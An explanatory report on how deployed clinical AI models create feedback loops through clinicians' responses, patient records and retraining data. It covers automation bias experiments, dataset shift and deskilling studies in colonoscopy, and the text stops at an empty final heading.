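# Feedback loops in deployed clinical AI: how models change clinicians, patient records and their own retraining data

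## How a clinical model is deployed, used and retrained

A clinical model is software that takes in data about a patient and gives a clinician an output, such as a percentage risk, a mark on a scan or a draft of a note. Its developers build it by fitting it to the records of earlier patients. When a hospital starts using the model, doctors and nurses respond to its output, and their responses change what happens to patients and what goes into the records. People then use those records to judge whether the model works, and sometimes to train its next version. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes behaviour or records and so affects the data used to judge or retrain it.

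### Three kinds of system

Hospitals have used risk scores for decades. A risk score uses data in the electronic health record, the hospital's computer file on each patient, to estimate the probability of a future event. A common example is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill but is treatable, so a warning some hours ahead looks valuable. Epic, the leading US vendor of record systems, has a sepsis score. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) describes its more than 40 inputs, which cover demographics, vital signs, recent laboratory results, chronic diagnoses, drains, airways and wounds, and medication orders. Medication orders reflect what clinicians have already decided to do, so the inputs include human judgement before anyone has seen a score.

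Detection aids work on images. During a colonoscopy, for instance, the software can draw a box on the live video around tissue that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether to look more closely. The box disappears after a moment, and the record shows only what the endoscopist removed and what the pathologist found.

The most common generative tool is the ambient scribe, which drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation for the doctor to correct and sign. The note then becomes part of the patient's history. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that this text also goes into the datasets developers use to build later medical models. Unless the hospital records which sentences the software wrote, people who assemble these datasets cannot tell them from the doctor's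 own.

### How many hospitals use them

The best national figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 hospitals. They found that 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI. For predictive AI, they report 69% in their table and 66% in their text. Ambient scribes were the most common single use, at 73% of hospitals, while 70% predicted risks for inpatients and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. These are weighted estimates from a survey that 55% of hospitals answered, and a hospital could answer "yes" whether it had one model on one ward or dozens of models.

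Generative AI has spread very fast in US hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, not the headline 77%, so use roughly doubled and slightly exceeded hospitals' plans.

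The trend for predictive AI is less clear. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals had models inside the record system in 2023 and 71% did in 2024. The 2025 figure is 57%. It seems unlikely that so many hospitals switched their models off, since 70% reported predicting inpatient risk that year. The 2025 results count models inside and outside the record system separately, and a change in the questions may have moved some answers from one category to the other.

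### Once round the loop

Septic shock is the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure falls dangerously low. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that forecasts low blood pressure within the next six hours in ward patients with sepsis. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the alert puts one patient's risk at 80%. A doctor responds by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and by 8 p.m. the patient's blood pressure has not dropped.

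The record now contains a high score, a burst of treatment and the outcome "no shock". Some months later, a data team draws a training set from the year's records, which includes this patient as someone with alarming vital signs who did not go into shock. With enough patients like this one, the next version of the model will give the same vital signs a lower score. The alert may well have been right about what would have happened without treatment, but the record has no field for that untreated outcome.

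Balcarcel and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not observe it on a ward. They call it a negative feedback loop because acting on the prediction prevents the predicted outcome. In a positive loop, acting on the prediction makes the outcome more likely, as when doctors withhold treatment from a patient who is predicted to do poorly. Any step in the loop can also fail. Doctors may ignore the alert or follow it when it is wrong (automation bias), and the hospital may never retrain the model.

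Balcarcel and colleagues borrow a distinction from *Sapiens*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, between systems that react to predictions and systems that do not. The weather does not react to a forecast, but the price of oil does. If a news report forecasts a rise of $20 next week, people buy at once, and the price may rise by more than the forecast. Models in intensive care are mostly like oil price forecasts, because the purpose of predicting a patient's decline is to stop it. A risk score that nobody acts on would be like a weather forecast. Detection aids are somewhere in between. The software does not affect whether a polyp is present, but the box it shows on the screen may well affect whether anyone finds the polyp, removes it and sends it to a pathologist.

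### The basic measures of performance

Hospitals and developers judge these models with a few measures, all of which depend on the outcome in the patient record. Here are ten invented ward patients. An alert goes off when a patient's predicted risk is 50% or more.

| Patient | Predicted risk of shock | Alert | Went into shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 70% | yes | no |
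| D | 60% | yes | yes |
| E | 35% | no | no |
| F | 25% | no | yes |
| G | 15% | no | no |
| H | 10% | no | no |
| I | 8% | no | no |
| J | 7% | no | no |

The last column is the label, the recorded answer that developers train a model to predict and later use to score it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Four patients went into shock and the model flagged three of them, so its sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 17%, because the model flagged one of the six patients who did not go into shock.

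Moving the alert line changes all three numbers but not the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures only how the model ranks patients. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so random scoring would give about 0.5. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the patient who went into shock has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

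Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. This invented model is very well calibrated. The four flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 75%, and three of them went into shock. The other six have an average predicted risk of just under 17%, and one of them went into shock.

A model's calibration can get worse while its ranking of patients stays the same. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.875 because the order of the patients would not change. But the model would predict two cases where there were four, and no patient would reach the 50% threshold, so the alert would never go off. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a milder example from practice, a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking held steady while calibration got worse.

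If the alert brings a doctor to patient B in time and B never goes into shock, only B's label changes. The same ten scores then give an AUROC of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 29%.

### Shifts with an outside cause

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is now used on. A feedback loop is one cause. Many other causes, such as a change of coding system, have nothing to do with the model.

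Yang and colleagues studied how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. They could not access the commercial models, so they built replicas from the published lists of inputs, using records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained the replicas on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. One replica used Epic's inputs in a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes measurements in time order. Its AUROC fell from an initial 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

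The main cause was the hospital's move in October 2015 from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international list of diagnosis codes. A network trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. When Yang and colleagues retrained the network without diagnosis codes, its AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The codes do not explain the whole decline, though, because a simpler logistic regression model lost about 0.08 over the same years with or without them.

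Part of the remaining change may come from the label. Yang and colleagues used a research definition of sepsis that requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and microbiological samples at around the same time. Over the years the hospital took fewer samples in the first hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Clinicians the team interviewed suspected that the cause was the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships, which had brought in different patients and perhaps different habits. If they are right, alerts did not cause the shift. But the label changed because doctors' ordering changed, and an alert that prompts doctors to order tests could change it in the same way.

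Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data changes, where X is a patient's measurements and Y is the label. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of patients. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model built on elderly people and then used on younger ones. Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, as in an outbreak. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for a patient with given measurements. New diagnostic guidelines can cause it. The septic shock alert can too, because patients with the same vital signs as before now get more treatment, and fewer of them go into shock.

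A drop in a model's performance does not by itself show what caused it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One of them estimates the risk that a patient will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, staff would have had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to about 136. In this case the cause was easy to find. The hospital had started to run the model on a much broader group of patients, and the number for the original group was still about 22.

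The other model, LACE+, predicts readmission within 30 days, and its results are harder to interpret. In the last year of follow-up, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to drift down. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean that care was better or that the score was losing calibration. Some patients may also have been readmitted to a different hospital, which the records would not show.

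### How models get updated

The way a model is updated after launch determines how much the data it has influenced can change it in turn. Recalibration adjusts only the level of the scores, for example by lowering them 10 points if they run 10 points too high. Retraining fits the model again, wholly or in part, on newer data. Retraining is more thorough but not always better. Davis and colleagues warn that it can overfit, picking up accidents of a small sample, and that it may do no better than recalibration.

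Many products are locked, meaning their formulas stay fixed once they are in use. A locked model's effects cannot change its formula, but the hospital still checks the model against outcomes it has influenced.

Other models change when their owner issues a new version, and the interval varies widely. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) compare two scores in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. The owners of QRISK, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, update it every year. EuroSCORE, which estimates risk in heart surgery, got its second version about 13 years after the first, although surgical results had improved so quickly that the original was soon out of date. Davis and colleagues add that the American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models twice a year.

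A hospital can also adjust a model to its own patients, as Vanderbilt did with LACE+, which is in the public domain. Some commercial licences forbid local recalibration and retraining. The last option is continuous learning, in which the model adapts as each new patient's data arrive. Researchers have studied it a good deal, but Jenkins and colleagues found that health care rarely uses it.

Jenkins and colleagues call updating "relatively uncommon", and Davis and colleagues wrote that health care still relied mainly on static models. Neither gives percentages, and both judgements are several years old. The nearest recent figures are on where models come from. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, 74% had models from the company behind their record system, 68% had models from other outside developers and 55% had built some themselves. Hospitals therefore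 probably depend on outside developers to decide when many of their models are updated. Chang and colleagues report that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, and 58% did it for all or most of their models.

Generative tools raise a further difficulty because the underlying language model can change without the hospital doing anything. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the ordinary randomness of such models, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

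When teams retrain a model, they usually either add the new records to the old ones or use only the recent records, and the choice is arbitrary, according to Jenkins and colleagues. This choice matters a great deal for the feedback loop because it determines how much of the training set dates from after the model went live. Davis and colleagues point out that researchers developed the usual updating methods mainly on research databases. In a live system, a successful tool changes treatment and improves outcomes, and an update fitted to those outcomes may remove the signals that made the tool useful.

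## Why clinicians follow wrong outputs

A wrong output has little effect on patients or their records unless a clinician acts on it. Hospitals rely on doctors and nurses to catch a model's mistakes, but in experiments clinicians often accept those mistakes. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

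The definition covers errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion, for example by giving antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert. A clinician makes an error of omission by missing something the system did not flag, such as a polyp that had no box around it during an endoscopy. An error of commission usually leaves something in the record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, while an error of omission may leave nothing.

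### A mammography experiment with planted errors

In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

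| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were about twice as accurate as the others, but they still got more than half of the grades wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

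These figures do not measure how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. The experiment used no real AI system, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experimenters set the error rate at 12 in 40, which Sánchez points out is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the two cannot be separated.

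### Cancers that the software missed

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews examined errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. It is still worrying, because errors of omission are harder to guard against. A reader can check a marked area by looking at it again, but checking that the software has missed nothing requires searching the whole image, which is the work the software is meant to reduce.

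### What makes deference more likely

One reason clinicians follow wrong outputs is that the system is usually right. Suppose it is right 95 times in 100, and a doctor can't quickly tell which five outputs are wrong. Checking every output takes a lot of time and catches few mistakes, so the doctor is tempted to stop checking. As the system improves, the temptation grows and the doctor gets less practice at spotting its errors. This argument rests mainly on incentives. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions, but every reader saw them, so the experiment cannot show how much they added to the readers' trust.

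A heavy workload should have a similar effect, since people who are tired or interrupted are less vigilant, but there is little direct evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant helped doctors less when they had seen more simulated patients in the previous two hours. The estimate was in that direction but could easily have been due to chance. It was also an estimate of the doctors' overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether busy doctors followed more of the wrong suggestions.

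Clinicians are probably much more likely to follow a wrong output when it is hard to check. Sánchez argues that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at one spot, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose requires much the same reasoning as making it unaided. This would explain why AI has helped doctors in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but has helped less in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

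The evidence on inexperience is better, though mixed. Besides the mammography results, the newsletter article *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports an experiment in which 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced physicians gave a wrong diagnosis after inaccurate advice. Some of that difference may not come from the advice, because less experienced doctors make more mistakes anyway. In a language-model trial with 101 radiologists, the AI's advice had much the same effect on more and less experienced doctors.

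People also defer more to an AI recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, according to research described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. The effect held for physicians as well as laypeople and was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. But correct suggestions are also more useful early. Other research on diagnostic support has found that suggestions improve accuracy if they arrive before the doctor has formed a hypothesis and do little good afterwards.

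Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. In practice, a model can mislead more clinicians than a mistaken colleague can, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

### Wrong advice from language models

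Language models give advice in prose that can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of what happens when that advice contains mistakes. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six short written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor was meant to be able to spot them.

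In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, blinded reviewers gave doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group offered unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group offered partly wrong advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the drop in correct diagnoses on those cases was probably about twice as large, or nearly 30 percentage points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

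Training therefore did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that accuracy warnings beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

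Cusacovich and colleagues did include doctors working alone. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran hidden from the doctor. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

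The hidden suggestions make this design particularly useful because they show how often doctors make the same errors without seeing the assistant's output. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestions were visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they were hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +37. Hard cases mislead doctors and language models in similar ways, so agreement with a wrong output does not prove that the output caused the mistake. Some over-reliance is likely, but the study was too small to establish it.

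The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 8 points lower. One reason for caution is that the researchers measured difficulty by how badly unassisted doctors did on each case. With only about three unassisted attempts per case, some cases probably counted as hard because a few doctors happened to do badly on them, and the next doctors would have done better with or without help. The doctors working alone also could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

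### Explanations

One possible remedy is to have the model explain its reasoning, so that the doctor can see where it went wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

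Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given a plain diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses helped little. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering a sixth.

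Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came without. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the benefit may come from better answers. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for correctness, but its advantage was no longer significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all formats. Spitzer and colleagues note that the AI's help may have mattered less in those cases.

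Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations improved the students' decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The most likely reason is that an explanation is partly an argument for the AI's answer, and students may be less able than radiologists to find the flaw in that argument.

Many explanation tools calculate an approximate account of a prediction after the model has made it, and two such tools can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation of this kind may increase a doctor's trust without making it easier to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

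### Good advice, followed and refused

Clinicians would not always do better by deferring less to AI. The largest trial in Sánchez's review, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

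This is compatible with the experiments on planted errors, because deference does more harm when the system is wrong more often. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of images, which gives an overall accuracy of about 62%. If the system were wrong for only 5% of images and the readers behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be about 77%. But their behavior might change, since a more reliable system could make them check less.

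Some clinicians also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians complex vignettes and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Sánchez reports that among 50 physicians, the median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. In the radiology trial, a quarter of responses in the five-item group departed from a correct top diagnosis when its justification was faulty.

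*Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried out a decision-support system, offers one possible reason. Many of the physicians preferred to make their own full assessment first and then use the recommendation to question that assessment. When they could no longer follow the system's reasons, they often went back to their own judgement. This is a sensible defence against errors, but it also means that a correct recommendation may have no effect if its rationale is unclear.

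### From vignettes to wards

Vignette experiments are good at showing whether wrong advice causes doctors to do worse, because the researchers know the right answer and decide which doctors see which advice. Hospital records rarely allow this, since they do not show what a doctor would have decided without the software.

The experiments cannot show how often doctors follow wrong outputs at work, and it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the rate. *Do as AI say*, which used eight cases in a web-based tool, notes that such a tool does not convey the risk of a real decision and leaves out the conversations doctors have about their patients. Doctors at work can also examine the patient again or order another test. All these differences should make it easier to reject bad advice at work than in the experiment. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward is busy, may see dozens of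 outputs in a shift and has no reason to suspect that half of them contain planted errors.

Nearly all of these experiments also lasted only one session. Over months, doctors might discover where a system is weak and adjust their trust, but this depends on whether they learn from what happens to their patients.

### When outcomes fail to correct trust

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and analysed the answers of 223 of them, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Participants reported their own profession, which the researchers did not independently check. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned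 whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The recovery column below is calculated from the average treatment rates.

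| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Expected recovery, treated and untreated together | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated according to the label and continued to believe it. Members of the public did the same in an earlier study by the same group. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general opinion of AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in AI may therefore learn little about how far they defer to it.

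Some of this deference was reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues concede. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the label against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. The evidence in the first experiment was also weaker than it looks, because an average physician treated about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the "low" label. In samples that small, chance could easily produce a 20-point gap between the recovery rates, so a physician who initially believed in a modest difference would have seen little to contradict it.

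That defence does not work for the second experiment. Across all 60 patients, an average physician could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones, which was enough to show that the drug's effect was probably within about 25 points of zero. Yet the ratings were 68 and 47. One likely cause is that the physicians saw so many recoveries after treatment. In the "high" group they left only six or seven patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that untreated patients recovered just as often. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly, though this correlation cannot show which came first.

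Feedback in these experiments was better than most clinicians ever get. It was immediate and complete, and each patient had one disease and one possible treatment. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for a year or more, if at all. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a false sepsis alert sees that the patient does not develop sepsis, and may well credit the alert. Clinicians also see a model's outputs one patient at a time, which makes its overall accuracy very hard to judge.

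The first experiment also contains a small positive feedback loop. The label led physicians to give an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of them recovered (65% against 48%). A developer who checked the classification against those outcomes, without accounting for who had received the drug, would conclude that the classification worked.

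## How regular use changes unaided skill and reasoning

Automation bias affects decisions clinicians make while the system is running. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion but reads as well as ever with the software off has lost no skill. Months of regular use could have a more lasting effect by changing how well clinicians work alone. To find out, researchers have to measure how clinicians perform after the system is taken away.

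HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) reproduces part of a *Lancet* essay that names three effects of AI use on clinical skill. Deskilling occurs when a clinician who has relied on a system for a task loses the ability to do it unaided. Never-skilling occurs when a trainee doesn't acquire a skill because the system did the work from which the trainee would have learnt it. Mis-skilling is learning the system's errors, as when a trainee learns from a model to overrate a harmless shadow and continues to do so when reading images alone.

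Age alone does not determine which of these risks a clinician faces. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that a doctor with long general experience may still understand a particular illness poorly. The paper also classes abandoning a correct judgement after wrong advice as mis-skilling. That seems too broad, since a clinician who does this but would get the next case right without AI has shown only automation bias.

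### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Their usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from about the three months before the software arrived with those from the three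 months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival to give staff time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Detection fell at all four centres, though it rose for four endoscopists. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

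The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after as before (0.063 versus 0.062 per colonoscopy). But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval includes an increase or decrease of about half.

A change in workload is the most serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, excluding the first 100 at each centre. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which could have shown whether the endoscopists hurried. They also did not know why 37% of the patients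 had come for a colonoscopy, so they could adjust only partly for the change in patients.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This may explain why the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. It explains the average fall less convincingly, because nothing suggests that the researchers chose the four centres for their high starting rates.

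Detection was also lower than expected with AI switched on. In the later period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, so the expected rate with the same patients and the same vigilance would be around 36%. They suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because regular use of AI had already made endoscopists worse at the unassisted colonoscopies used for comparison. But detection would also fall, with or without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists were more rushed. The study cannot show which explanation is correct.

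If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have lost vigilance more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated drift in performance is unlikely, because the skills of such experienced people would hardly change in a few months. The same argument counts against deskilling in the strict sense, since an endoscopist with 28 years of practice probably does not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors responded to the study in letters to the journal. In one letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far over the bowel wall when AI was on. They take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's cue instead of searching systematically. Such a habit could carry over to days without the software, but might disappear quickly. In their reply,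 Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after endoscopists stop using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies in the trial.

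The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's endoscopy registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a pathology result. Endoscopists estimate the size themselves by comparing the polyp with an instrument.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
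| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in any phase, with three doing worse at the end than at the start and three doing better.

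The trial is larger than the Polish study but could still have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with detection falling from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, during which they would normally improve. No comparison group went without AI throughout, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

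### Whether the two studies conflict

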